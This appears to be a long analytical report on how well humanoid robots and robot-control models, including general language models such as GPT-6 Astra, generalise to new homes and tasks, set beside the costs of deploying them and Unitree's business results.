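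π0's successor went into real homes. For *π0.5* (2025), researchers took wheeled robots with two arms to three homes that were not in the training data. The robots put dishes in the sink, clothes in a laundry basket and loose items in a drawer, which took about two to five minutes each time. The results average ten attempts at each task, and they measure progress, so a robot that puts half the dishes in the sink scores about 50%.

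The researchers also used mock homes to test how many training locations a robot needs. They trained versions of the model on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, and performance generally rose with the number of locations. On those four household tasks, the version trained on 104 other locations did about as well as one trained on the test homes themselves.

Figure ran the largest test in September 2026. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its humanoids tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels using a model called Helix 2.5. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the living-room task, with no partial credit. An attempt failed if a person had to step in for safety.

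The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). A model with the same task training, but without Figure's large collection of recordings of people, succeeded 9% of the time. If the living-room task also succeeded 56% of the time, the robot must have handled each toy correctly about 96% of the time, which would make it good at each step but not yet dependable over a whole room. It was also slow, taking more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 智东西.

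Passing Wang's 80/80 criterion requires an overall score of at least 64%, so these robots would have failed his test however their successes were spread across the homes. Their 237 successes in unfamiliar homes can't be luck, so it goes too far to claim that the model doesn't generalise at all, as others in the industry do according to the headline of 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). But the robots had already practised all three tasks elsewhere, so the test shows generalisation to new homes and objects, not to new kinds of work.

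### Why independent tests matter

Figure and Physical Intelligence both tested their own robots. Tests by people who don't sell the model are smaller, and most don't involve homes. In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) notes that real-robot tests typically use fewer than 25 attempts per condition. If a robot succeeds in 16 of 20 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 92%. He tested four public VLAs on one type of robot arm and measured speed as well as success. The best was about seven times slower than a person controlling the same arm remotely.

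*VLA-REPLICA* (2026) offers a cheap test set-up that any laboratory can copy. Of the nine models tested on it, π0.5 had the best average score on familiar tasks, but MolmoAct2 had the best on unfamiliar ones. A customer who chose by the familiar-task score would therefore have picked the wrong model for a new room.

*RoboArena* (2025) has evaluators at different sites choose their own tasks and compare two models at a time, instead of using standard rooms. More than 600 comparisons produced a ranking of seven models. These tests are closer to the variety of real homes, but the ranking shows only which models are better than others, and even the best may fail most of the time.

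### Is the physical mismatch the main cause?

Models also get worse when the scene changes in simulation, where gears can be modelled without play and the test robot is identical to the training robot. In *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026), π0.5 lost 18.7 to 31.8 percentage points in every category of task when researchers randomised the simulated scenes. Systems run by general-purpose language models changed by at most 8 points in any category. The mismatch Wang describes can't explain π0.5's loss. A more likely explanation is that π0.5 had learned to rely on details of the training scenes that were irrelevant to the task.

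Tests on real robot arms can distinguish failures of understanding from failures of movement. In *UniWAM* (2026), researchers put up to 18 objects in front of a two-armed robot and recorded whether it went for the right object in the right way, and whether it finished the task. The model π0.5 finished in about 54% of attempts. It chose wrongly in about 39% and failed after choosing correctly in only about 6%. The researchers' own model chose wrongly in 17.5% of attempts and failed after choosing correctly in 15%.

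π0.5 therefore had some trouble with the last centimetres of a grasp, but that was not its main problem. Grasping may be a bigger problem for Unitree, because a five-fingered hand on a balancing humanoid has more ways to miss than a simple gripper, which can close on many objects without much precision. As a robot gets better at choosing the right object, failed grasps will make up a larger share of its remaining failures.

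A change of room often brings several of these problems at once. *From Foundation to Application* (2026) tested robots on two long household jobs, sorting a refrigerator and cleaning a stove, with 15 attempts in each setting. Performance fell further on the refrigerator job. The researchers explain that this test changed both the robot's starting position and the kinds of object it had to handle.

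### Recordings of people or recordings of robots?

The *π0.5* experiment suggests that the variety of training data matters more than the quantity, though the most popular remedy is to collect more. Each version of the model trained on the same number of samples, so the improvement from 3 locations to 104 came from seeing more places. In a related test, Physical Intelligence reported that the full model picked up the requested object 86% of the time, compared with 66% for a version trained without recordings from robot arms the company had set up in many other homes. An hour of recording in each of 100 homes would probably help Unitree more than another 100 hours in its own meeting room.

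More robot data still helps. *UniWAM* found that increasing it from 250 to 5,000 hours raised average task completion in changed simulated scenes from 35% to 67%. The gain averaged about 7 percentage points per doubling, with no sign of levelling off.

Recordings of people are much cheaper, because making them doesn't require a robot. They can also capture skills that remote control misses. At the July panel in Shanghai, Xu Danfei cited kneading dough, picking up a thin card and holding a door with an elbow, 雷峰网 reported. 腾讯科技 quotes Figure as saying its collection grows by about 35 minutes of human recordings every second. At that rate, it would gain about 50,000 hours a day.

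A person's arm has different joints and proportions from a robot's. *UniT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by describing a movement partly by its visible effect on the scene. A person and a humanoid may bend their elbows differently to lift a box, but the box rises in both cases.

The benefit of human data depends on the amount and the task. In the *UniWAM* experiments, human data made the model worse when training data was scarce and began to help at about 1,000 hours. With roughly 5,000 hours each of human and robot data, the human recordings added about 5 percentage points in changed scenes.

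Albaba and colleagues found a similar split on a real G1. In 30 movement tests, VioLA succeeded 12 times when trained only on human data, 24 times when trained only on robot data, and all 30 times when trained on both. On tasks with objects, the robot-only version succeeded in 33 of 35 attempts and the combined version in 31. That difference could be chance, but human data didn't help the G1 with grasping as it did with bending, which the robot-only version failed all five times.

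Figure's jump from 9% to 56% is probably the best evidence for human recordings, but the comparison somewhat overstates their benefit. The 9% model started from random weights, while most developers start from a model already trained on images and text, as Figure did with the previous version of Helix. Figure's test doesn't show how much the human recordings would add to a model like that.

Hand-held grippers are a compromise. A person does the task with the gripper, so the recording shows a robot's fingers without the need for the rest of the robot. *RDT2* reports more than 10,000 hours of recordings collected this way.

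### Touch and practice

Touch sensors address Wang's last centimetres most directly, because they can detect a cup slipping before its movement shows on camera. Figure has added force readings to its model's inputs (*Scaling Helix*) and, later, fingertip sensors and palm cameras (*Introducing Helix 02*). The Figure 03 robots in the 30-home test have this hardware, but the test varied only the human recordings, so it provides no evidence of how much touch contributed.

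Using touch sensing also conflicts somewhat with learning from human video, because ordinary video contains no force readings. Robots with touch sensors can record these readings, but collecting data on robots is slow.

Reinforcement learning helps in another way, by giving the robot experience of its own mistakes. After practice, Physical Intelligence's robot failed about half as often at laundry and espresso tasks. Because it had practised those tasks, the result doesn't show that it would do better in an unfamiliar kitchen.

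*π0.7* tries to apply such lessons in other places. Its training data includes failed attempts, labelled for speed, mistakes and quality (from 1 to 5). The instructions at run time specify good work, as the laundry robot's positive labels did, so the model doesn't copy the clumsy attempts. Physical Intelligence reports that π0.7 follows a wide range of instructions in kitchens and bedrooms it has never seen. This is probably the most promising way to use practice for generalisation, because a robot trained on many failures is more likely to recognise a new one.

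### VLAs or world models?

Researchers also disagree about which kind of model is more likely to cope with a new room. A VLA starts from a model that has learned from images and text on the web, so it may recognise an unusual kettle that no robot has touched. Its supporters think a robot needs this broad knowledge most in an unfamiliar kitchen. Critics reply that a VLA learns only which movement to make, not what the movement will do to the kettle.

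A world-action model instead inherits a video generator's knowledge of how things fall, slide and fold. Its supporters argue that physics is the same in every kitchen. But a model that predicts accurately how a cup will fall can still be bad at working out which cup the user means. *UniWAM* accepts both criticisms and combines the two types of model.

The results on 50 simulated two-armed tasks don't favour either side. Each model was trained on tidy scenes, then tested on either similar scenes or ones with different backgrounds, table heights and clutter. The figures come from *UniWAM*, except those for *SWAM* (2026), another world-action model.

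| Model | Type | Success in familiar scenes | Success in changed scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial Forcing | VLA | 77% | 27% |
| π0.5 | VLA | 71% | 46% |
| GigaBrain-0.7 | VLA | 67% | 68% |
| FastWAM | World-action | 70% | 1% |
| OpenWAM-α | World-action | 89% | 49% |
| SWAM | World-action | 88% | 62% |
| UniWAM | Combined | 75% | 68% |

Some VLAs and world-action models hold up well and others collapse, so the training data and method seem to matter more than the type of model. Albaba and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training three versions of VioLA on the same data. On real tasks with objects, the two versions built on VLAs succeeded in 31 and 16 of 35 attempts, and the version built on a world-action model succeeded in 9. On movement tasks, the world-action version and the better VLA both succeeded in 30 of 30 attempts, and the other VLA succeeded in 20. The world-action version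 also took about 250 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 160 for the better VLA, and the longer delay reduces precision when something is moving.

The two camps are borrowing from each other. π0.7 is a VLA, but it uses a separate world model that generates an image of what the scene should look like after the next part of the task. Unitree's WLA-1.0 also combines language, prediction and action.

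If Unitree's loop ever chooses between such models by itself, the test it uses will matter more than the theory. A coding agent that tested them in familiar scenes would pick OpenWAM-α, which succeeds 89% of the time, over GigaBrain-0.7, which succeeds 67% of the time. In changed scenes, however, GigaBrain-0.7's success rate is 19 percentage points higher than OpenWAM-α's.

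## Can general-purpose models such as GPT-6 control robots?

Wang shortened his forecast in October mainly because of GPT-6. OpenAI released its first version, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. If such models can control robots, the robots could improve whenever an AI company releases a better model, which now happens every few months. Otherwise, robot makers still have to record thousands of hours of robots at work, and 2027 looks much too early.

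According to China Daily, Wang said at the Shanghai fair that Unitree was trying GPT-6 on "all kinds of robots" with very good results, and that GPT-7 might completely solve the current bottlenecks. In Hangzhou, he said GPT-6 had brought the first signs of a breakthrough, according to 财联社. Neither report names the tasks Unitree tested or gives a success rate, so the useful evidence comes from tests on other groups' robots.

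### Ways to connect a language model to a robot

To get a robot arm to put a red block in a bowl, a language model could choose from a list of ready-made skills, such as "pick up the block" and "move to the bowl". *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) explains that Google tried this in 2022 with a system called SayCan. The model could work out that cleaning up a spill starts with fetching a rag, but other software had to produce the movements, which turned out to be the harder part.

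The model could also write a program that finds the block, closes the gripper and checks the result. Once the program works, the robot can run it without the model. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) describes a test of this on a robot with two arms and three cameras. Programs developed with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ran without the model 30 times on each of eight tasks and succeeded 92% of the time.

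A more direct method is to show the model camera images and let it choose where the hand should go next. It gives three coordinates for the position, three angles for the tilt, and a setting for the gripper. Ordinary software then works out the joint angles, a calculation called inverse kinematics. For a flat arm with two segments of lengths a and b, the hand is at

x = a cos θ₁ + b cos(θ₁ + θ₂)
y = a sin θ₁ + b sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

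The software finds angles θ₁ and θ₂ that put the hand at the x and y the model chose. If both segments are 30 centimetres long and the hand has to be 30 centimetres out and 30 up, one answer is a level upper arm and an elbow bent by 90°. Robotics software has routinely done this calculation for decades, so the model doesn't have to.

The remaining method is to let a large model plan for a smaller, faster one. Google DeepMind (2025) built its Gemini Robotics 1.5 system this way. A planning model breaks the job into steps, estimates its progress and passes each step in plain language to a model that moves the robot. Many humanoids now use two models like this, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026).

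Anthropic tested language models on robots in July 2026 and found that they mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised an already trained controller. None could control a humanoid without such a controller.

*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared control methods on one two-armed robot at the data company Toloka. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 90% of the time when it steered from camera images, compared with 30% for conventional control software on the same test. When Astra could only choose from ready-made motions by reading their descriptions, it succeeded 25% of the time on an easier test, probably because a fixed motion can't adapt to a block lying at an odd angle. Wang's "very good" results could therefore depend as much on how Unitree connected GPT-6 as on the model.

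### Blocks, puzzle pieces and T-shirts

In September, Chinese reports on GPT-6 most often quoted a RoboCurve test in which GPT-6 Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials and Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 8 of 20. RoboCurve is a start-up that tests AI models on physical robots and has published its testing software, according to its profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that before each move, the model received the position of a two-armed robot's arms and images from one camera overhead and one on each wrist. The model then gave target positions for both hands.

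Twenty trials leave a lot of room for luck. A standard way to estimate how much is the Wilson interval. If a robot succeeds in a share p of n trials, its true success rate probably lies between

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z = 1.96 gives a range that would contain the true rate about 95% of the time.

| Task and model | Successes | Plausible true success rate |
|---|---|---|
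| Block in bowl, GPT-6 Astra | 19 of 20 | 76% to 99% |
| Block in bowl, Claude Fable 5.1 | 8 of 20 | 22% to 61% |
| Puzzle piece in slot, GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 20 | 3% to 30% |

Astra's range for blocks doesn't overlap with either of the other two, so it was almost certainly better with blocks than Fable 5.1 was, and better with blocks than with puzzle pieces. But the test can't show whether Astra drops one block in four or one in a hundred, a difference that would matter to a customer.

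The puzzle task was to fit a round piece into the matching slot. Astra usually found the piece, gripped its knob and carried it close to the slot, then failed to push it in. Wang complains about these last few millimetres. The slot may allow an error of only one or two millimetres, compared with several centimetres for a bowl.

A lack of touch probably isn't the whole explanation. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges says he expected inserting a key to require force sensing. Physical Intelligence's robots learned it from video alone, after people steered them through the task hundreds of times. Astra had no comparable practice with the puzzle. It also waits between moves, so it can't make the small, quick corrections a person makes when a key catches on the edge of the lock.

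Later models have done better on physical robots. Ember-0, a test run by the robotics company XDOF, has 16 tasks for a two-armed robot, with 30 trials of each. In one task, the robot has to pull a towel to bring a distant soft toy within reach. In another, it tilts a tray so that a ball rolls into a bowl. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports an average success rate of 41.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier.

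GPT-6.2 Astra also tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, two tasks no earlier model had completed on this test. Earlier models had failed the T-shirt task in all 143 valid attempts. Both tasks involve soft material that changes shape when the robot touches it, so the progress extends beyond planning. XDOF expects the test to become too easy for models soon, but the robot's success rate is still only 41.2%.

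### Ten jobs for a simulated Unitree robot

The best test of language models on a humanoid so far is Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). Each model controls a simulated copy of Unitree's G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The model gets five practice attempts at each task and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It then makes ten scored attempts, each in a new room with different lighting and layout.

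GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra's results are very uneven. The last row of the table shows Astra's 61 successes minus those in the other rows.

| Task | Goal | GPT-6.2 Astra's successes |
|---|---|---|
| Toy piano | Play a given melody | 10 of 10 |
| Abacus | Add a number to the one shown | 10 of 10 |
| Conveyor | Fit a part onto a cart that the conveyor brings | 10 of 10 |
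| Walking | Reach a goal without moving a package | 10 of 10 |
| Laundry | Move all the clothes from a chair into a washing machine | 0 of 10 |
| Chess, box to shelf, dishwasher, pour-over coffee, watering plants | Play a checkmate, place the box or dish, pour with little spilled | 21 of 50 |

Every model passed every walking attempt, but none got any clothing into the washing machine, and together they got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts. Both tasks involve moving something awkward into a confined space. Clothes sag and hang over the edge of the drum, and a plate has to go between the prongs of the rack at the right angle.

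Unitree's videos show real G1s loading a dishwasher, but Unitree has hours of recordings of that task, while the language models had five practice attempts. For this kind of work, recordings of the task may still help more than general intelligence.

The conveyor result suggests the opposite. Astra had to seat the part fully on the cart, which sounds much like the puzzle task, and it succeeded every time. It was a newer model than the one that failed with the puzzle, and it had practised. It was also working in a simulator, where the parts may fit more predictably than real ones. A trial with a physical G1 and a real cart would show which of these differences mattered most.

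RoboColiseum, another simulated test, compares general models with models built for robots. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that the general models scored much higher on following instructions and understanding space. But Paimon, a model built for robots, beat all four general models, including GPT-6 Astra, on a group of tasks such as opening doors and pouring.

One failure occurred because the general model didn't know how to hold a cooking pot. It recognised the pot but gripped it awkwardly. With an instruction to hold the handles, it lifted the pot properly with both hands. A better language model might not need this hint. The system also needed a record of its earlier moves. The full system succeeded in all four layouts of a task with blocks and a box, but without that record it failed in two. Both times it picked up the block, then kept repeating the same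 unsuccessful attempt to place it.

### Delay and cost

Williams reports that GPT-6 Astra pauses for seconds at a time between movements, so it would reach for a spot that a sliding cup had long since left. In one RoboColiseum test, the robot took about 32 minutes and made 17 planning decisions per task, or nearly two minutes per decision, including the time taken by the movements and the simulator.

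A model this slow can't keep a walking robot balanced. 机器之心 describes an experiment in which Astra tried to set the joint positions of a simulated Unitree Go1 robot dog 50 times a second, as a trained walking controller does. The simulator had to pause for every answer, whereas a real robot would have fallen over before the second one arrived. It took 250 answers to produce about five seconds of walking, which is more than 12 minutes of waiting if each answer took three seconds.

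Some of the delay comes from the internet connection. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay published at MIT, lists slow connections and slow thinking as limits but expects engineers to overcome both. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra is too large to run on board a robot, so a robot would probably still need a small local model in case the connection fails. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thought one large model could eventually handle both reasoning and movement. For now, Shen's argument is stronger, at least for robots that have to keep their balance.

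Cost is the other problem. GPT-6 Astra launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). If each move needs 4,000 tokens of images and instructions and 800 tokens of reply, it costs 8 cents, split evenly between input and output, and a job of 60 moves costs $4.80. Toropov's actual cost was about $5 per attempt. At that price, putting away 14 toys one at a time would cost about $70.

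Hard tasks cost more per success because most attempts fail. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model fully finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks on RoboDojo's real robots, and that each finished task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115. If failed attempts take as long and cost as much as successful ones, a single attempt takes about 3 minutes and costs about $11.50. At the same cost per attempt, a model that succeeded nine times in ten would bring the cost of a finished task down to about $13.

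Writing a program in advance avoids most of this expense and delay. If an agent spends $500 developing a program and the robot runs it 10,000 times, the model costs 5 cents per run, and the robot never waits for an answer. However, the program may fail in situations the agent didn't foresee. In the SEAR tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded more than twice as often when it steered the arms live as when it wrote programs beforehand. But the 92% that Opus 5.5's programs achieved shows that programs can be reliable on some tasks. Writing programs in advance is also the use of GPT-6 closest to Unitree's loop, in which a language model does the engineer's work and a faster system moves the robot.

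### Models built for robots

Google DeepMind makes both general models and models for robots. On 10 November 2026 it announced Gemini Robotics 2.5. According to the announcement, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a humanoid running DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success in a proof of concept.

The 96% success rate at Mercedes is much higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's 41.2% on Ember-0, but the tasks are hardly comparable. A production line presents the same kinds of part in roughly the same place, while Ember-0's tasks range from tying knots to rolling balls. The Mercedes result shows that a model built for robots can do useful work on a real line, but not that the robot could do an unfamiliar job, which Wang's 80/80 criterion requires. A 96% success rate also still means one failure in 25, so a robot that packed a part every minute would fail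 about twice an hour.

DeepMind gave more detail about the previous version, Gemini Robotics 2, which can control a humanoid from its feet to its fingertips. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* says that the model can adapt to a new machine within hours, but that the company's own figures show it is slow and clumsy at the most delicate tasks. According to DeepMind figures listed in humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, an Apollo humanoid picked things up from a table 68% of the time and from the floor 46% of the time. With a more dexterous pair of hands, it succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in.

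The two bulb tasks use the same hand and nearly the same twisting motion. But to screw a bulb in, the robot first has to line up the thread, and a small error there ruins the attempt. So as of July, specialised training hadn't solved fine alignment either.

Models built for robots have their clearest advantage in speed. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* says that safe operation requires a delay of less than a second. The planning model it describes can find the right moment in a video to switch tasks, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. If the coffee flows at 20 millilitres a second, that is about 19 millilitres too much or too little, which matters more for an espresso than for a large mug.

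### Would GPT-7 remove the bottleneck?

According to Playground, a company that ranks robot-control models, the best model's odds of outscoring Physical Intelligence's π0 on the same benchmark doubled about every five months until September, and have doubled about every five weeks since. In Playground's index, each 400 points of lead multiplies the odds by 10. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, leads π0 by about 800 points, so its odds are about 100 to 1. General language models hold the top two places in the index.

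The new, faster trend supports Wang's October optimism, since the two models behind it, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, came out after he shortened his forecast. But the trend depends heavily on them. They added 281 points within eight days, which multiplies the odds by about five, while models built for robots have stayed on the slower trend. Playground projects that in a year the top system will finish about nine in ten of the hardest RoboDojo tasks if the fast pace lasts, and about a quarter at the slower pace. That range is too wide to conclude much about 2027.

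A smarter GPT-7 wouldn't necessarily control robots better. Across 21 language models, Playground found that those better at coding were usually better at controlling robots too. But GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating was 382 points higher than its coding scores predicted, while Google's general model improved greatly at coding from Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon but gained only 70 points with robots. Playground suspects that some companies have begun training their general models specifically for robots, though its public results can't confirm this. If so, GPT-7's value to Unitree depends on both its general intelligence and how much OpenAI trains it for robots.

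OpenAI has a reason to provide that training. 机器之心 reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the company will build humanoids. The training would make Wang's forecast more likely to come true but would not necessarily help Unitree, because OpenAI would be a competitor as well as the supplier of the model Wang is counting on.

The tests suggest that planning is no longer the main obstacle in short tasks. Current models can find the block, work out the sum on the abacus and understand that pulling a towel will bring the toy closer. They are much less reliable once the hand touches something. This is improving too, and GPT-7 may no longer fail at puzzle pieces.

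The tests provide much less evidence about how a humanoid would perform in an unfamiliar home. The physical tests used arms at a bench, and the G1 was tested only in simulation, where the models had practised each task before trying it in a different room. A robot that waited several seconds before each move could still pass the 80/80 test, but GPT-7 would have to be much faster, or leave the movements to a faster model, before people would want to use such a robot for household tasks such as carrying soup.

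## What keeps humanoid robots from being sold for everyday work?

A robot that can do a job may still be a bad purchase, because employers pay for finished work. In August, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Wang named two obstacles, low efficiency and the need to retrain the robots for every new task. Both still applied in October. According to China Daily, Unitree had robots in car factories and was testing others in homes, but Wang described the factory work of Unitree and its rivals as pilot programmes. He thought the industry could very likely overcome both obstacles in the next few years.

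TechNode's *Unitree CEO says robot capability comparable to 10-year-old* (2026) reports that in February Wang also blamed low yields in making core components (too many parts come out faulty) and a lack of standardised jobs for robots. He put large-scale commercial use three to five years away, or ten at most. The lack of standardised jobs makes the retraining problem worse, because a maker has to train the robot for each customer who wants something slightly different.

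### Who buys the robots now?

Unitree sells its humanoids mostly for research and education, which brought in about three quarters of its humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025. Factories and other industrial work brought in under 5%. Both figures appear in Josef Chen's essay *I Toured Unitree's Factory. I'm More Bullish on the West Than Ever* (2026). Chen, who visited the Hangzhou factory in November and compared what he saw with Unitree's filings, adds that at least half of what Unitree files as "industry" is robots that guide visitors around companies.

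*China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics* (Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki, 2026) estimates that up to 250 Unitree humanoids went into productive pilots or deployments in 2025. That is just under 5% of the roughly 5,500 that Unitree shipped, which is consistent with Chen's figure. People steered most of these robots by remote control, so the share working on their own was even smaller.

The G1 can suit university researchers, who buy it to spend months training it, but no warehouse would want it because that training would be an added expense.

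The research market has still been good business for Unitree. The table combines figures from the company's prospectus (May 2026 draft) with gross margins reported by 郑 (2026) in *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发*. Gross margin is the share of the price left after the cost of making the product.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue, million yuan | 159 | 393 | 1,699 |
| Humanoid revenue, million yuan | 3 | 107 | 868 |
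| Robot dog revenue, million yuan | 119 | 231 | 698 |
| Gross margin on humanoids | 88% | 69% | 63% |
| Gross margin on robot dogs | 44% | 52% | 57% |
| Research spending, million yuan | 50 | 70 | 145 |

Dividing the 2025 humanoid revenue by 5,500 robots gives an average price of about 158,000 yuan, or $24,000 at October's exchange rate. At a 63% margin, each robot cost about $8,700 to make. Knuhtsen and colleagues priced the G1's parts with suppliers and got a total of $8,976. The two figures may be close partly by luck, because the average covers several models, but Unitree clearly isn't selling its humanoids at a loss to win customers.

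Unitree's rivals charge more or sell fewer robots. UBTECH, another Chinese maker, sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025 for 820 million yuan, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026). That is about 760,000 yuan each, nearly five times Unitree's average price. The American companies Figure and Agility each delivered roughly 150 robots that year, according to Fast Company's *Unitree just brought the Transformer robot into real life*. But Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* (2026) cites two research firms that put the Chinese maker AgiBot ahead of Unitree in humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026.

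Unitree could also lose customers for political reasons. It earned about 44% of its main revenue abroad in 2025. In June 2026 three American lawmakers introduced a bill to ban Chinese robots deemed a threat to national security, Campbell reports, and one of its sponsors singled out Unitree.

### Slower growth after the listing

Unitree listed on the Shanghai exchange on 19 August 2026 at 150.80 yuan a share. The price touched 1,100 yuan that day and closed 460% above the issue price, then fell 19% the next day and another 2% the day after. By 15 October it was down to 404 yuan. It then rose 72% to close at 695.90 yuan on 28 October. That valued Unitree at 281 billion yuan, according to Caixin's *宇树发布上市后首份财报* (2026).

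Wang's remarks coincided with some of these swings. A Caixin headline from 20 August reported a 15% drop at the opening alongside his statement that robots were not yet ready for large-scale use in factories. Another, from 23 October, reported a rise to the daily limit alongside his suggestion that general AI models might solve physical AI. Investors seem to value Unitree more for the prospect of an AI breakthrough than for the research robots it sells today.

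Unitree published its first results as a listed company on 28 October. Third-quarter revenue rose by 70% from a year earlier to 665 million yuan, but profit fell by 17% to 113 million. Research spending had risen by 250%, mostly to pay for AI models, computing power, new products and more staff. 财经网's *宇树科技发布第三季度报告* (2026) reports that profit was also 49% lower than in the second quarter.

Nine-month profit rose by 271%, but only because a large one-off charge for employee shares had depressed the 2025 figure. Excluding one-off items, profit fell by 19%. Revenue grew by 56% over the nine months, after more than quadrupling in 2025. In its prospectus, Unitree ties its 2025 growth closely to a worldwide surge of excitement about embodied AI, and warns that the excitement is fading and competition is getting tougher.

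Unitree will use the money from its listing mainly to solve the problems Wang describes. It planned to raise 4.20 billion yuan and spend 2.02 billion of it on AI models, hence the often-quoted "nearly half". But the sale was expected to raise about 6.10 billion before costs, according to China Daily, so the share for AI models would be about a third. Unitree plans to spend 624 million on its planned factory.

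### When does a robot pay for itself?

Consider a warehouse that needs light boxes moved from carts to a conveyor belt. A worker costs $30 an hour and moves 120 boxes. A G1 costs $27,300, lasts two years, has no resale value and needs 15% of its price each year for servicing. The wage and the robot's costs come from Knuhtsen and colleagues, while the box count is invented. If the robot is on duty for two eight-hour shifts on 250 days a year, or 4,000 hours, it costs

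(27,300 / 2 + 0.15 × 27,300) / 4,000 ≈ $4.44 an hour

A robot that never needed help would therefore break even at 4.44 / 30 ≈ 15% of the worker's pace, or about 18 boxes an hour. So slowness alone doesn't rule out humanoids where wages are high.

Failures are more expensive. Suppose the robot drops a box, and a worker spends two minutes picking it up, putting it on the belt and restarting the robot. That costs $1, but a box moved successfully saves only 25 cents, so one failure wipes out the savings from four boxes. In general, the robot saves money if

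v × w − v × N × (1 − p) × (m / 60) × w > c

where w is the worker's hourly cost, N the number of boxes the worker moves per hour, v the robot's pace as a fraction of the worker's, p its success rate, m the minutes of help per failure and c the robot's hourly cost. The table shows the success rate at which it breaks even. (It ignores the time the robot stands still while waiting for help.)

| Worker's hourly cost | Robot's pace compared with the worker | Success rate needed, 2 minutes' help per failure | Success rate needed, 10 minutes' help per failure |
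|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | One fifth | 93.5% | 98.7% |
| $30 | One third | 86.1% | 97.2% |
| $30 | One half | 82.4% | 96.5% |
| $30 | Equal | 78.7% | 95.7% |
| $6 | One half | Never pays | Never pays |
| $6 | Four fifths | 98.1% | 99.6% |
| $6 | Equal | 93.5% | 98.7% |

A third of the worker's pace is a reasonable guess for a G1. Customers told Knuhtsen and colleagues that the G1 handles light boxes about as fast as Agility's humanoid, Digit, which moved 66 an hour in a demonstration. But a G1 works for 10 to 15 minutes and then must cool down for 5 to 10. If it spends 40% of its time cooling, it averages about 40 boxes an hour. At that pace, and with the 96% success rate that Google DeepMind reported for car parts, a G1 would pay for itself if each failure took two minutes to fix, but not if it took ten.

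The $6 rows show why Unitree may find it hardest to sell working robots at home. If a Chinese factory worker costs $6 an hour, a robot with the same running costs has to reach 74% of the worker's pace before it saves anything, even if it never fails. A slower robot would save money there only if its price fell or it lasted longer, and both could happen. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that the G1's price fell from over $50,000 in 12 to 18 months and that some buyers now pay well under $20,000.

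Remote control adds an operator's wage to the cost of the robot. If an operator who costs $30 an hour steers one robot all day, the robot has to work 15% faster than the warehouse worker it replaces to break even. With an operator who costs $8 an hour, it breaks even at (4.44 + 8) / 30 ≈ 41% of the worker's pace. Knuhtsen and colleagues assume full remote control and still find the G1 cheaper than a $30 worker. For a robot slower than the worker, that can only be true if operators cost much less than $30 or each of them handles several robots, so the saving would come largely from cheaper human labour.

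Retraining adds a fixed cost to every new job. Suppose it takes $20,000 of recordings and engineers' time to teach the robot to move these boxes. If it then works at a third of the worker's pace, succeeds 95% of the time and needs two minutes of help after each failure, it saves about $3.56 an hour, or $14,000 a year. A customer with one robot would need about 17 months of its 24-month working life to recover the training cost, while a customer with 30 could spread that cost across them and recover it in less than three weeks. Until robots generalise better, they make most sense for large companies with many identical jobs, but those companies can also most easily afford a conveyor or a purpose-built machine.

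### Will shops and hotels come before factories?

Wang expects commercial services to adopt robots before homes or industry do, but Unitree's share filing puts industrial settings first and household services and elder care later, according to Notebookcheck's *Beyond kung fu*. The usual argument for starting with factories is that they are controlled places, where a robot handles the same objects every day and the public stays out.

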